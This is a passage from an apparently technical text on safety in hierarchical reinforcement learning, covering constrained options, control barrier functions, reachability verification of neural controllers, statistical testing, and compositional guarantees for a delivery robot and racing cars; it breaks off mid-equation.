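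The designer divides the states into blocks, such as the rooms of a building, and supplies a small high-level model that predicts, for each high-level action, which block the agent will enter next. The prediction can also depend on the previous block, because an agent that enters the corridor from the lobby may be much closer to the lift than one that enters from the ward. An option starts when the agent enters a block and stops when it leaves.

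The training problem is to find an option that performs as well as the model predicts. If $T$ is the number of steps before the option leaves its block, $p_B$ is the model's target for exits into the neighbouring block $B$, and $\tau$ is a tolerance, the option must maximise the reward it collects inside its block subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^T\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the option exits into } B\}\right] \ge p_B - \tau \quad \text{for every } B.$$

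The left-hand side is the option's expected return under a reward of 1 for arriving in $B$. The problem is therefore a CMDP with one constraint for each neighbouring block, and any suitable algorithm can solve it, including one with a Lagrange multiplier.

Cipollone and colleagues give an example with $\gamma = 0.95$, a target of 0.6 and a tolerance of 0.09, so the left-hand side must be at least 0.51. From one entry, the exit is 11 steps away, and $0.95^{11}$ is about 0.57, which is enough. From another entry to the same block, the exit is 21 steps away, and $0.95^{21}$ is only 0.34. No option can meet the target from both entries, so the designer must lower the target or redraw the blocks. Learning this during training is useful because a high-level policy that relied on the original model would depend on a result the option cannot achieve.

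The discount combines speed and reliability in one number, which makes the constraint hard to interpret as a safety requirement. An option that always leaves after 21 steps scores 0.34, and so does one that leaves after 11 steps on 60% of runs and gets stuck on the rest. The constraint also sets a minimum for exits into the right block but no maximum for exits elsewhere. In the example, an option that always takes 11 steps must reach the right block on about 90% of runs. On the other 10%, it may leave by any other exit, such as the top of a staircase. An engineer can add separate cost limits to the same CMDP for these exits and for collisions inside the block, which the exit constraints also don't cover.

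Suppose that every option meets its constraints from every possible entry state and collects at least as much reward as the model predicts. The composed agent's value then falls short of the model's prediction by at most

$$\frac{\tau\, n}{(1-\gamma)(1-\bar\gamma)},$$

where $n$ is the number of blocks and $\bar\gamma$ is the high-level model's discount factor. With three blocks, both discount factors at 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.09, this comes to 108. Rewards in this framework lie between 0 and 1 per step, so no agent can earn more than 20 in total and the bound is useless. To guarantee a shortfall below 1, the tolerance would have to be less than about 0.0008.

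The RARL algorithm sets up a separate CMDP learner for each combination of previous block, current block and high-level action. Once a learner finds a good enough option, RARL stores the option and does not train it again. If the option earns less reward than the high-level model predicted, RARL lowers the prediction and plans again. It doesn't correct the model's transitions, so the designer has to get those right.

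RARL also checks its constraints on average over the entry states that occur in training, which is weaker than the condition the bound requires. Cipollone and colleagues have to assume that a stored option still meets its constraints after newer options change the states it starts from. They prove that RARL needs only a polynomial number of training episodes, but they report no experiments.

### Limiting every action

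None of the methods so far can stop the robot from carrying out a particular dangerous command. A control barrier function can, provided that engineers know how commands affect the robot's motion. It is a function $b(s)$ that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative elsewhere. In every safe state, at least one available action $u$ must satisfy

$$\dot{b}(s,u) + \kappa(b(s)) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot{b}$ is the rate at which $b$ changes under that action, and $\kappa$ is a strictly increasing function with $\kappa(0) = 0$. The limit on how fast $b$ may shrink therefore tightens as $b$ nears zero, and at zero it may not shrink at all. The guarantee lasts only as long as the model is correct.

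For example, the delivery robot might be moving at speed $v$ towards a person who is standing still at distance $x$. It can brake at up to 0.5 m/s² and should stop at least 0.3 metres away. The obvious choice, $b = x - 0.3$, doesn't work, because at any moment this gap is shrinking at speed $v$ whatever the robot's acceleration. The function has to include the braking distance:

$$b = x - 0.3 - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 0.5}.$$

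With $\kappa(b) = b$ and time in seconds, the condition becomes a limit on the robot's acceleration $u$:

$$u \le 0.5\left(\frac{b}{v} - 1\right).$$

The table shows this limit at a speed of 1 m/s.

| Distance to the person | $b$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 m | 2.0 | 0.5 m/s² |
| 2.3 m | 1.0 | 0 (hold speed) |
| 1.8 m | 0.5 | −0.25 m/s² |
| 1.3 m | 0 | −0.5 m/s² (full braking) |
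| 1.0 m | −0.3 | −0.65 m/s² (beyond the brakes) |

In the last row, the robot would have to brake harder than it can, so no permitted action exists. This happened in the corridor accident, and training could not have helped once the option had started. The function also defines an entry set, the states with $b \ge 0$, where an option may start. The robot needs 1.3 metres of clear floor at 1 m/s and 0.55 metres at 0.5 m/s, the limit that engineers set earlier for "cross the corridor".

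Ahmad and colleagues train options around such functions. Their cars have five: cruise, speed up, yield, change to the left lane and change to the right lane. "Speed up" ends when the car has gained a set amount of speed or run out of time. At each time step, the running option solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_{u,\,e}\ \ u^\top H u + F^\top u + w\,e$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \dot{b}_j + \kappa_j(b_j) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every hazard } j, \qquad \dot{V} + \eta(V) \le e.$$

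$V$ measures how far the car is from the option's target, for instance the squared difference between its speed and the desired speed. The second constraint pushes the car towards that target, but the slack variable $e$ can relax this requirement. The barrier constraints have no slack, so when the two conflict, the car misses its target speed rather than reducing its safety margin.

A neural network supplies the adjustable quantities, including $H$, $F$, $w$ and the shape of each $\kappa_j$. The training algorithm differentiates the solution of the optimisation problem with respect to these quantities, so it can learn a driving style while the constraints apply from the first episode. Ahmad and colleagues express the overall safety requirement as $\mathbb{E}[\min(0,b)] \ge 0$. This requires $b$ to be non-negative with probability one, not just on average, because $\min(0,b)$ is never positive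 and so positive values of $b$ cannot offset negative ones.

In tests with 15 to 40 cars in each of the five traffic scenarios, 97% to 99% of cars using the method succeeded, compared with 85% for the best rival in the easiest scenario and 11% in the hardest. When the network's outputs were fixed at extreme values instead of learned, the success rate was zero in four scenarios and 52% in the fifth. When the high-level policy picked options at random, success in the bottleneck fell from 99% to 65%, even though every option kept its barrier constraints. The success rate counts both crashes and cars that never arrived as failures, so this drop doesn't show how much safety was lost.

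The barrier constraints use a simplified car model, but the simulator uses a full physics engine, so the safety proof does not fully cover the simulated cars. A wrong model can cause accidents. If the floor is wet and the delivery robot can brake at only 0.25 m/s², a robot moving at 1 m/s that begins full braking 1.3 metres from a person will hit them at about 0.6 m/s. Engineers who expect wet floors should put 0.25 m/s² into the barrier function from the start, which increases the required distance at 1 m/s to 2.3 metres.

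Solving an optimisation problem at every step is slow. Guo and colleagues avoid it with a *constraint manifold*. They write each safety constraint as $h(s) \le 0$ and add a variable $\mu \ge 0$ for the remaining room, so that

$$h(s) + \mu = 0.$$

The pairs $(s,\mu)$ that satisfy this equation form a surface, and the system is safe as long as it stays on it. The controller keeps it there with a direct formula with three parts. One cancels any motion that would carry the system off the surface, another corrects small numerical errors, and the last moves the agent along the surface towards its subgoal. The variable $\mu$ changes more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. As in the corridor example, the safety margin includes the braking distance. Guo and colleagues estimate that 200,000 training iterations take 9.4 hours with this controller and 137 hours with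 one based on barrier functions and optimisation.

Guo and colleagues use a low-level controller with no learned parameters. Only the high-level policy learns, and it sends each agent a new subgoal every eight steps. Because the controller never changes, the high-level policy doesn't have to keep adapting to it. However, engineers must be able to specify all of the low-level behaviour, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suitable for contact-rich tasks such as handling objects.

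Between 98.6% and 99.9% of agents stayed safe in the six tasks. Guo and colleagues trace the remaining violations to gaps between their proof and the simulation:

- The proof covers continuous time, but the controller acts in discrete steps. A robot that moves at 1 m/s and issues ten commands a second travels 10 centimetres between commands.
- Each agent tracks only its three nearest neighbours. A fourth has no constraint until it becomes one of the nearest three, when it may already be too close.
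- An agent on a flat surface has two independent controls, so it can satisfy at most two constraints exactly when both are at their limits. With three, the controller has to compromise.
- Agents estimate their neighbours' positions and speeds from their own observations, which contain errors.

The safety margin between two agents also assumes that both will brake. Two delivery robots approaching each other, each moving at 1 m/s, would get a margin of 2 metres. If only one brakes, they will cover a total of 3 metres before it stops. Engineers should not use this margin for people, who may be looking at their phones and not stop.

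### Choosing a method and recognising failure

For fast physical hazards, engineers should limit every action if they have a reliable model of how the robot moves and brakes. Without one, the next best choice is a cost limit with a multiplier, ideally trained in a simulator, where collisions are harmless. A cost limit also suits requirements that a barrier function can't easily express, such as limiting how long the robot blocks doorways. Exit constraints address a separate problem, the handover to the next option, so they are worth adding to whichever method the engineers choose. A variance penalty makes sense only when nobody can define the harm in advance, and even then it should not be the only protection.

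Some signs of failure appear during training, before anyone tests the option on its own. With a variance penalty, the clearest sign is that returns become steadier while the score collapses, as in Q\*bert. With a multiplier, engineers should plot $\lambda$ over time. If it keeps climbing, training has not found a way to meet the limit, perhaps because the option cannot be safe from some of its starting states. If $\lambda$ swings up and down, the option is alternating between unsafe and overly cautious behaviour, and the last saved version could be either. Exit constraints can hold on average but fail from one entrance, so engineers should measure each entrance separately. With barrier functions, they should record every step where the optimisation problem has no solution, because each one means the option started outside its entry set or the model is wrong.

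An option can also stay safe by never finishing. When Guo and colleagues used their safe controller to send simulated drones straight to their goals, 99.6% stayed safe, but only 42.9% also reached their goals. Learned subgoals raised the second figure to 93.7% with the same controller. For vehicles that steer like bicycles, the controller raised the share that stayed safe from 61% to 97% but lowered the success rate from 59% to 55%. Even with learned subgoals, about a third of these vehicles stayed safe without reaching their goals. Ahmad and colleagues saw a similar problem when they narrowed the lanes from 3.5 to 3.25 metres. Success at the intersection fell from 97% to 90%, partly because cars got stuck changing lanes and ran out of time.

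A robot that stops permanently in the middle of a corridor meets the requirement never to enter an unsafe state. It fails a reach-avoid requirement with a time limit, because it must also reach its goal in time. Engineers should therefore use a time-limited reach-avoid requirement for any option that has to arrive somewhere, and count every timeout as a failure.

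## Checking one option on its own

When training ends, engineers have an option that seems to work, and they need to know whether it meets its reach-avoid requirement from every state in its entry set $E$. With exit set $X$, unsafe states $U$ and time limit $T$, the claim to check is that, for every starting state $s_0$ in $E$,

$$\text{there is a } t \le T \text{ such that } s_t \in X \text{ and } s_k \notin U \text{ for all } k \le t,$$

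and that the option does not stop before step $t$. Without this last condition, "cross the corridor" could stop halfway, next to an open door, and still pass because it would have reached the lift if it had kept going.

The entry set for this option might contain every state in which the robot is at the start of the corridor, within 20 centimetres of the centre line and moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second. There are infinitely many such states, so engineers cannot try them all. They can instead prove the claim for a mathematical model of the robot, or run the option from a sample of starting states and work out how often it could fail. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) points out that industry relies heavily on sampling because it works for almost any system, but that sampling cannot provide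 a formal guarantee.

### Following every state at once

The usual proof method is *reachability analysis*. A program starts with the whole entry set and computes a region that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then after two steps, and so on up to $T$. If none of these regions overlaps $U$ and one of them lies entirely inside $X$, the option meets its requirement in the model.

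The exact regions have complicated shapes, so the program replaces them with simpler ones, such as boxes, that are slightly too big. This excess can grow quickly. Suppose a robot is $x$ centimetres from the centre line and its steering halves this distance at every step, to $x - 0.5x$. If $x$ starts between 0 and 20, the true range after one step is 0 to 10. A crude program treats the two $x$'s as unrelated. It subtracts any number between 0 and 10 from any number between 0 and 20, and gets a range of −10 to 20, which is 50% wider than the starting range. After ten steps, the program allows for a spread of 11.5 metres when the true spread is 0.2 millimetres. It can't rule out a collision with the wall, although the robot is almost exactly on the centre line. A failed check like this doesn't show that the option is unsafe.

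Better programs avoid this mistake by tracking how each later state depends on the starting state. They also cut the entry set into small pieces and prove the claim for each piece. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. Ten slices per variable make 10,000 pieces for four variables and a trillion for twelve. Checking a single option instead of the whole agent helps in every case, because the errors have fewer steps to grow.

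### A proof for five kinds of track

In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues applied this idea to a simulated F1/10 car, a small autonomous racing car. The track is 1.5 metres wide and is made from five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. They aimed to prove that the car never hits a wall on any track made from these segments, in any order. The car steers using a LiDAR scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest wall along a set of laser rays.

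The model is a *hybrid automaton*, which describes a system that changes smoothly most of the time but occasionally jumps. It has a finite list of modes, differential equations for each mode, and rules for switching between modes. Here each kind of segment is a mode, and the equations describe how the car's position, heading and speed change as it steers. When the car crosses the end of a segment, the automaton switches mode and recalculates the car's position relative to the new segment. Any segment can follow any other, so a single automaton covers every track built from these segments.

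Each mode has a *pre-region* and a *post-region*, which correspond to an option's entry set and exit set. The proof needs two conditions:

- *Mode safety and progress*: from every state in the pre-region, the car reaches the post-region without touching a wall, and it doesn't leave the segment at any other point first.
- *Switching safety*: every switch from a post-region puts the car in the pre-region of the next segment.

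If the car also starts in a pre-region, it stays safe forever and keeps completing segments. Switching safety is easy to check because it only requires comparing two boxes after a change of coordinates. Checking mode safety and progress involves the neural networks and takes nearly all the work.

The car does not choose the order of the segments, but it must recognise which kind it is in, and a separate set of networks does this. Ivanov and colleagues do not assume that these networks are right. The scanner has a range of 5 metres, so a sharp turn further away looks like a straight. One network identifies the kind of each new segment, and five others, one for each kind, detect when the car has left it. If the first network picks the wrong kind, the exit detector for that kind should report an exit at the next step, and the first network then classifies the segment again. The proof for each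 segment covers this whole process, including any steering network that a wrong guess might switch on.

This makes the result much stronger, but the five proofs are not fully separate. A wrong guess on a straight can put the sharp-turn network in control, so retraining that network may also invalidate the proof for straights.

#### Finding the regions

Pre- and post-regions are hard to choose by hand because where a car may start one segment depends on where it can finish the previous one. Ivanov and colleagues wrote an algorithm that alternates between simulating runs and fitting boxes to the results. If a run from some state ends in a crash, the pre-region must exclude that state. If a run starts inside the pre-region and ends safely but outside the post-region, the post-region must grow to include the end point.

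For example, suppose a pre-region extends 5 centimetres to the right of the centre line, and a run that starts at 4 centimetres ends at 7. The post-region must then extend to 7 centimetres, and so must the next segment's pre-region. If new runs from the enlarged region all end within 7 centimetres, the boxes fit together. If one crashes, no consistent set of boxes exists for this controller, and the search fails. The algorithm chooses the smallest boxes that fit, but they are only candidates, because simulated runs cannot cover every state.

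The pre-region from this search is only 8 centimetres wide and 24 centimetres long. Within it, the car's heading may vary by about 0.4 degrees in total, and its speed must be exactly 2.4 metres per second, the top speed at the fixed throttle setting. Ivanov and colleagues enlarged the regions slightly for the proof. A car that enters a turn at 2 metres per second is outside the region, so the proof doesn't apply to it, even though the slower car might well be safer.

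#### What the proof cost

Ivanov and colleagues checked each segment with Verisig, a tool that converts a neural network into a hybrid automaton and joins it to the automaton for the car. This works for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, because these functions satisfy simple differential equations. A second program, Flow\*, computes the reachable regions. Verisig can only prove that a bad event never happens, so the researchers set a time limit and defined the bad event as not reaching the post-region by then.

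The steering networks had two layers of 64 neurons according to the main text, although an appendix gives 32. They took 21 laser rays as input, whereas the real scanner has 1,081. The table shows the average time per piece and the implied total for each segment.

| Segment | Pieces | Hours per piece | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right | 1,000 | 5.80 | 5,800 |
| 90-degree left | 1,000 | 7.08 | 7,080 |
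| 120-degree right | 1,000 | 12.22 | 12,220 |
| 120-degree left | 1,000 | 11.41 | 11,410 |
| Straight, settling in | 20 | 0.93 | 19 |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The total is about 36,500 hours, or 19 days on the team's 80-core machine if every core stays busy. Training a steering network took about 15 minutes.

Verifying the straights took little computation because the proof used induction. Verisig showed that the car first settles into a narrow band, and that a car starting anywhere in this band returns to it further along the track. Repeating the second step extends the proof to straights of any length above a minimum.

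The neural networks accounted for only about 5% of the computing time on turns, while the laser rays accounted for most of it. When the car could be in a wide enough range of positions for one ray to hit either of two walls, Flow\* had to follow both cases. Some pieces split into more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. A delay in switching made this worse, because the controller takes a reading only every tenth of a second and the car can travel 24 centimetres into a new segment before it reacts. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, each turn needed only 20 pieces and all four turns together took about 210 hours. In a separate version, the controller received the car's exact position instead of a laser scan, and the whole proof took about four hours of computing.

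The team needed three or four attempts, with different reward functions, to get a controller they could verify. They rewarded it for returning to the middle of the lane after most turns, so that the car would finish where the next check could begin. They also trained single networks on a whole track, with up to 256 neurons per layer, but none completed a lap.

### Proving that one step never leaves a safe region

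Reachability analysis has to follow the option for its whole duration. An *inductive invariant* avoids this. It is a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave in a single step. The system therefore stays in the set and never reaches an unsafe state, however long the option runs. For a control barrier function $b$, the states with $b \ge 0$ form such a set if the controller keeps to the limit.

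Checking even one step can be hard when a large network chooses the action. General logic solvers handle such networks poorly, and tools built for networks often can't represent the network's environment. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, split the check in two using a *bridge*, a statement about what the network can output in each part of the region. A network verifier proves that the bridge is true, and a logic solver proves that any action the bridge allows keeps the system inside the region.

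In their example, a network moves an object around a rectangle. The horizontal position must stay between 0.25 and 0.95, and each step adds 0.1 times the network's output $a$. Suppose the verifier finds that $a$ lies between −1 and 3 over the whole range. These bounds would allow an object at 0.95 to move to 1.25, so the proof fails. The algorithm then cuts the range in half at 0.6 and checks each half. Suppose $a$ lies between 0 and 3 in the left half and between −1 and 0 in the right half. An object that starts in the left half ends up between 0.25 and 0.9, and one that starts in the right half ends up between 0.5 and 0.95. Both halves pass, so the proof is complete. If either had failed, the algorithm would have continued cutting.

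Zhou and Tripakis compared the split method with giving the whole step to the logic solver at once. With two layers of 56 neurons, the single-piece proof took 20 minutes in one version of the task and timed out after an hour in another, which had random variation in the movement. It timed out on every larger network. The split method took less than six seconds in all cases, with up to 1,024 neurons per layer. In one case, with two layers of 128 neurons, it disproved the claim, which means that the object can leave the proposed region in one step, though a different region might still have worked.

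The method divides the state space of a single controller into parts for the proof, so a successful proof gives no information about what happens when another option takes over. It also doesn't prove that the option reaches its exit set, which is half of the claim for an option. Somebody also has to propose the region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a 2026 tutorial, describes how to train a controller together with a function that certifies it, using counterexamples from failed proofs to improve both.

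### What the tools could prove by 2026

Verification tools have improved a great deal since the F1/10 proof. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares six tools on 12 standard problems, each with a neural controller, a simulated machine and a claim to check. Four of the claims are false. The paper's own tool, CLIPPER, proved six of the eight true ones on a single workstation. It tracks how later states depend on earlier ones, finds the point where its estimate is loosest, and splits the problem there, which can be in the middle of a run as well as at the start.

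In one problem, a simple car's controller has 500 neurons and makes 50 decisions. OVERTVerify, a 2022 tool, took four and a half hours to prove that the car reaches its target. CLIPPER took 79 seconds, and CORA, its strongest competitor, took 13. In another problem, a robot must reach a goal without entering an obstacle, a task much like that of an option with an exit set. CLIPPER took 865 seconds with an ordinary controller and 106 seconds with one of the same size that training had made less sensitive to small changes in its input. This kind of training could therefore help engineers who plan to prove something about an option.

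None of the six tools could verify a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a network of three 64-neuron layers, or a docking spacecraft with only four state variables but a network of two 256-neuron layers. Even a network of modest size can be too hard to verify, depending on how the machine moves and how large the entry set is. The comparison also approximated continuous motion in discrete steps, so the proofs do not cover what happens between steps.

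*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) instead combines forward analysis from the entry set with backward analysis from the exit set, and reports that this significantly outperforms earlier methods. For a 40-step option, a program could compute forward from the entry set for 20 steps, then work backward from the exit set to find a set of states from which the option is certain to reach it in the remaining 20. If the forward region fits inside the backward one, the option always reaches the exit set. Errors then build up over only 20 steps in each direction. Backward analysis is also well suited to finding an entry set, since it starts from the required result and computes where the option may begin.

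*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) turns a failed reachability analysis into constraints for repairing the controller. The method needs a controller that divides its inputs into a finite number of cells, which makes exact local repairs possible.

Not every tool that verifies neural networks can check an option, which requires verifying the network and the machine running together. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an annual competition for this kind of verification from another that covers networks in isolation, typically checking that similar inputs produce similar outputs. In the 2026 edition of the competition covering networks and machines together, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to 12 problems, as described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*.

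### Counting successful runs

Engineers who can't prove the claim can test it statistically. They draw a starting state at random from the entry set, run the option, and count a success if it reaches the exit set in time without entering an unsafe state. If the option succeeds with probability $p$, $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $p^n$.

An option with a 99% success rate gets through 299 runs without a failure with probability $0.99^{299}$, or 4.95%, and a worse option is even less likely to do so. If all 299 runs succeed, engineers can therefore claim a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. For a confidence level $c$, the number of clean runs must satisfy

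$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln p}.$$

The table gives this formula's results at 95% confidence. The times are based on 4 seconds per crossing and exclude the time needed to put the robot back.

| Success rate to show | Clean runs needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 20 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 3.3 hours |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | 14 days |

The requirement for "cross the corridor" was 99.9%. The thousand clean crossings before the accident support a claim of only 99.7%, so they would not have shown that the option met the requirement, even for crossings that start from a standstill.

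A single failure makes a large difference. If one run in 300 fails, the observed failure rate is 0.33%, but the true rate could plausibly be much higher. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate $q$ at which a test would have only a 5% chance of going this well:

$$(1-q)^{300} + 300\,q\,(1-q)^{299} = 0.05.$$

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.57%, so the test doesn't establish 99% success. A test that permits one failure needs 473 runs, and engineers must choose this rule before they start. If they plan for 299 clean runs and extend the test to 473 only after seeing a failure, an option with exactly 99% success has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

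Retraining between tests causes a bigger problem. Suppose a team retrains an option each time it fails a test, then tests it again. If ten successive versions all have success rates just below 99%, the chance that at least one of them passes is about 40%. To avoid this, the team can use one set of runs to find faults and keep the formal test for the final version. Proofs do not have this weakness. Ivanov and colleagues needed several attempts to get a controller they could verify, but that does not make the final proof less valid.

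The same problem arises when there are several options. Suppose engineers want to be 95% confident that all five of a robot's options succeed at least 99% of the time. If they run 299 tests on each, the chance of passing at least one bad option could be over 20%. By Boole's inequality, it is enough to allow a 1% chance of error for each option, which takes 459 clean runs per option, or 2,295 in total. (The result concerns five separate success rates; the chance that a whole sequence of options succeeds is lower.)

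The main advantage of testing is that the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables. A camera-driven option with a billion parameters needs the same 299 runs as one with 50 neurons.

However, like a limit on average cost, the test result depends on the mixture of starting states, while the original claim was about every state. Suppose an option always fails from one corner of its entry set, and 0.5% of random starts fall there. Its success rate is 99.5%, and it has a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Engineers can reduce this risk by dividing the entry set into groups, for example by speed and position, and testing each group separately. With ten groups and 95% confidence overall, each group needs 528 runs without a failure, and each result is still an average over its group.

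### What each method takes for granted

A proof covers every starting state, but only in the model. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) measured how much this limitation matters, using a real F1/10 car in a hallway. They trained 12 controllers that each used 21 laser rays. For ten of them, Verisig proved that the car would stay more than 0.3 metres from the walls during a seven-second run. The researchers then ran each controller in the hallway ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with none covered.

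The ten verified controllers hit a wall in 10 of 100 runs with the hallway's shiny surfaces covered and in 36 of 100 with them uncovered. One of them crashed in all ten of its runs in the uncovered hallway. The main cause was the laser scanner, which reports open space in a given direction when its ray bounces off a shiny surface. The model did not include these reflections. One of the two controllers that Verisig could not verify crashed less often than several of the verified ones, with no crashes in the covered hallway and two in the uncovered one.

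The difficulty of a proof did predict, to some extent, how safely a controller would drive the real car. Verisig first divided the 20-centimetre range of starting positions into half-centimetre pieces, and used smaller ones only when the proof failed. The seven controllers that passed with half-centimetre pieces were safe in 74% of runs in the unmodified hallway, compared with 40% for the three that needed smaller ones. Ten controllers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes sense. If small differences in position produce very different steering commands, the controller is harder to verify and the real car is less likely to drive safely.

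Modelling is even harder when the system uses a camera. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett also applied CLIPPER to an emergency braking system that uses images. A second neural network replaces the camera by generating an image for each distance, so the proof covers only the images that this network can produce. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 overview, lists scalability and obtaining correct and useful models of the environment among the current challenges in verifying reinforcement learning.

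Tests on the real machine don't need a model, but the runs must be independent, and their starting states and conditions must match those in service. If engineers do all 299 crossings in one afternoon, on the same dry floor with the same two colleagues walking past, they learn very little about wet floors or crowds. Tests in a simulator are inexpensive and harmless, but they need both a correct model and representative starting states. A failed run on the real machine reveals a real fault, whereas a failed proof may only mean that the program's estimate was too loose.

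It makes sense to use both testing and proof. Random simulations can quickly rule out bad versions, and CORA does this automatically, looking for a run that breaks the requirement before it attempts a proof. If no fault is found, engineers can try to prove the claim for a model that includes sensor errors and the worst expected floor. Fresh tests on the real machine then show whether the model was good enough. If an option is too complex to prove anything about, engineers can only test it, and they should report the result as a success rate for a particular mixture of starting states.

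### Judging a claim that an option is verified

Someone who reads that an option "is verified" should look for the following:

- A written entry set, with limits on speed and heading as well as position. The F1/10 car's pre-region shows how small such a set can be.
- An exit set and a time limit, as well as a set of unsafe states.
- A check of the network together with the machine it controls. A proof about the network alone doesn't rule out a collision.
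- A description of the model, including sensor faults, delays and disturbances, and some comparison with the real machine.
- An exact match between the version that engineers checked and the one in service. This includes any other network that can influence the option, such as one that recognises the surroundings.
- For a proof, a result for every piece of the entry set. In the 2020 study, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues stopped two of the 100 pieces for a controller with 41 laser rays after 24 hours, so the proof for that controller has gaps.
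- For a test, the number of runs and failures, the way engineers chose the starting states, and the rule for ending the test. The number of earlier versions that failed the same test matters too.

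## Combining checked options into a guarantee for the whole agent

Suppose engineers have shown that "cross the corridor", "enter the lift" and "deliver upstairs" each succeed with at least some known probability, and they now want a similar guarantee for the whole delivery, preferably before running the three options together. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only under certain conditions on how the options fit together. Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021) set out these conditions and proved them sufficient in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*. The 2023 extension, which introduced the labyrinth example, adds agents that see only camera images.

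### Options that fit together

For each option, let $I$ be the entry set and $F$ the exit set. Engineers claim that the option will reach $F$ in time with probability at least $p$ from any state in $I$. This claim is a simple *contract*, a statement that a component guarantees something if its surroundings meet a condition. Here the condition is that the high-level policy starts the option in $I$.

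A collection of options is *composable* if, for every pair $i$ and $j$,

$$F_i \subseteq I_j \quad \text{or} \quad F_i \cap I_j = \varnothing.$$

Each exit set must lie wholly inside or wholly outside each entry set. After an option succeeds, the same next options are available from every possible exit state, so the high-level policy doesn't need the robot's exact stopping position as an input.

The options in the corridor accident fail this test. The one that brings the robot out of the lift may end at any speed, so only part of its exit set is inside the entry set of "cross the corridor". Engineers can discover this before they train anything, because the condition involves only the sets. Neary and colleagues avoid the problem in a version of the labyrinth where the agent rolls a ball, because every entry and exit set contains the positions within 0.5 metres of a chosen point, at speeds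 of up to 0.5 metres per second.

### A small model of a large task

The framework then replaces the environment with a much smaller *high-level model*. The model merges all states from which exactly the same options can start, and treats the target set as a single goal state. For the delivery robot, this leaves five states: outside the post room, at the lift doors, in the lift, at the desk, and failed. The failed state represents every state outside the target set from which no option can start.

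Each option $c$ has one parameter, $p_c$, the probability that it moves the model to its successor state. With probability $1-p_c$, the model moves to the failure state, where the run ends. A collision, a timeout and a stop ten centimetres short of the exit set all count equally as failures.

The model only represents whether the agent reaches its goal. It accounts for lava in the labyrinth because touching lava ends the run before the agent reaches the exit. A delivery robot can still arrive after a collision, so engineers have to end each test run at the first collision and count that run as a failure.

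### The theorem and why it holds

Let $\mu$ be any high-level policy for a composable set of options. If every option $c$ succeeds with probability at least $p_c$ from every state in its entry set, then

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{environment}}(\text{reach the target} \mid \mu) \ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_{\text{model}}(\text{reach the goal} \mid \mu).$$

The composed agent does at least as well as the model predicts.

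Suppose the robot crosses the corridor with $p = 0.99$. The high-level policy then chooses the lift 70% of the time and a ramp otherwise. The lift option succeeds with $p = 0.98$ and the ramp option with $p = 0.95$. The model's two successful paths have probabilities $0.99 \times 0.7 \times 0.98 = 0.679$ and $0.99 \times 0.3 \times 0.95 = 0.282$, which add up to a success probability of 0.961.

In the building, each path corresponds to a huge number of different runs. The robot may pass the trolley on the left or the right and take 38 steps or 45. The proof shows that all the runs matching a path have a combined probability at least as high as the path's own. It goes one option at a time. At the start, both probabilities are 1. Now suppose that the claim holds up to the moment when option $c$ starts. The robot is somewhere in the entry set of $c$, with some probability $\alpha(s)$ of being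 in each state $s$. Nobody knows $\alpha$, because it depends on how the earlier options behaved. But if $\sigma_c(s)$ is the option's chance of success from $s$, then

$$\sum_s \alpha(s)\,\sigma_c(s) \ \ge\ p_c,$$

because an average of numbers that are all at least $p_c$ is itself at least $p_c$. The high-level policy chooses $c$ with the same probability in the model and in the building, so the claim still holds one option later. Finally, no run matches two different paths. The probabilities for separate paths can therefore be added without counting anything twice.

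The proof depends on two conditions. First, an option may remember only what it has observed since it started. If it kept memory from the previous option, it could behave differently on two visits to the same entry state, and $\sigma_c(s)$ would no longer be a single number. Second, the state must include everything that affects success. If a wheel wears down over the day, wear is part of the state, and the worst entry state is one with a worn wheel.

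### Dividing a target among the options

Engineers can also use the theorem in reverse, starting from a target for the whole task, such as 0.95, and calculating what each option must achieve. With two options in a row, the condition is $p_1 p_2 \ge 0.95$, and the sum $p_1 + p_2$ is smallest when both equal $\sqrt{0.95}$, or about 0.975.

When there are several routes, the calculation has to choose a route as well. Neary and colleagues introduce a variable $x(s,c)$, the expected number of times that option $c$ starts in model state $s$, and solve

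$$\min_{x,\,p}\ \sum_c p_c$$

subject to

$$\sum_c x(s,c) = \mathbf{1}\{s = s_0\} + \sum_{(s',c') \to s} x(s',c')\,p_{c'} \quad \text{for every } s \text{ except goal and failure},$$

$$\sum_{(s',c') \to \text{goal}} x(s',c')\,p_{c'} \ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

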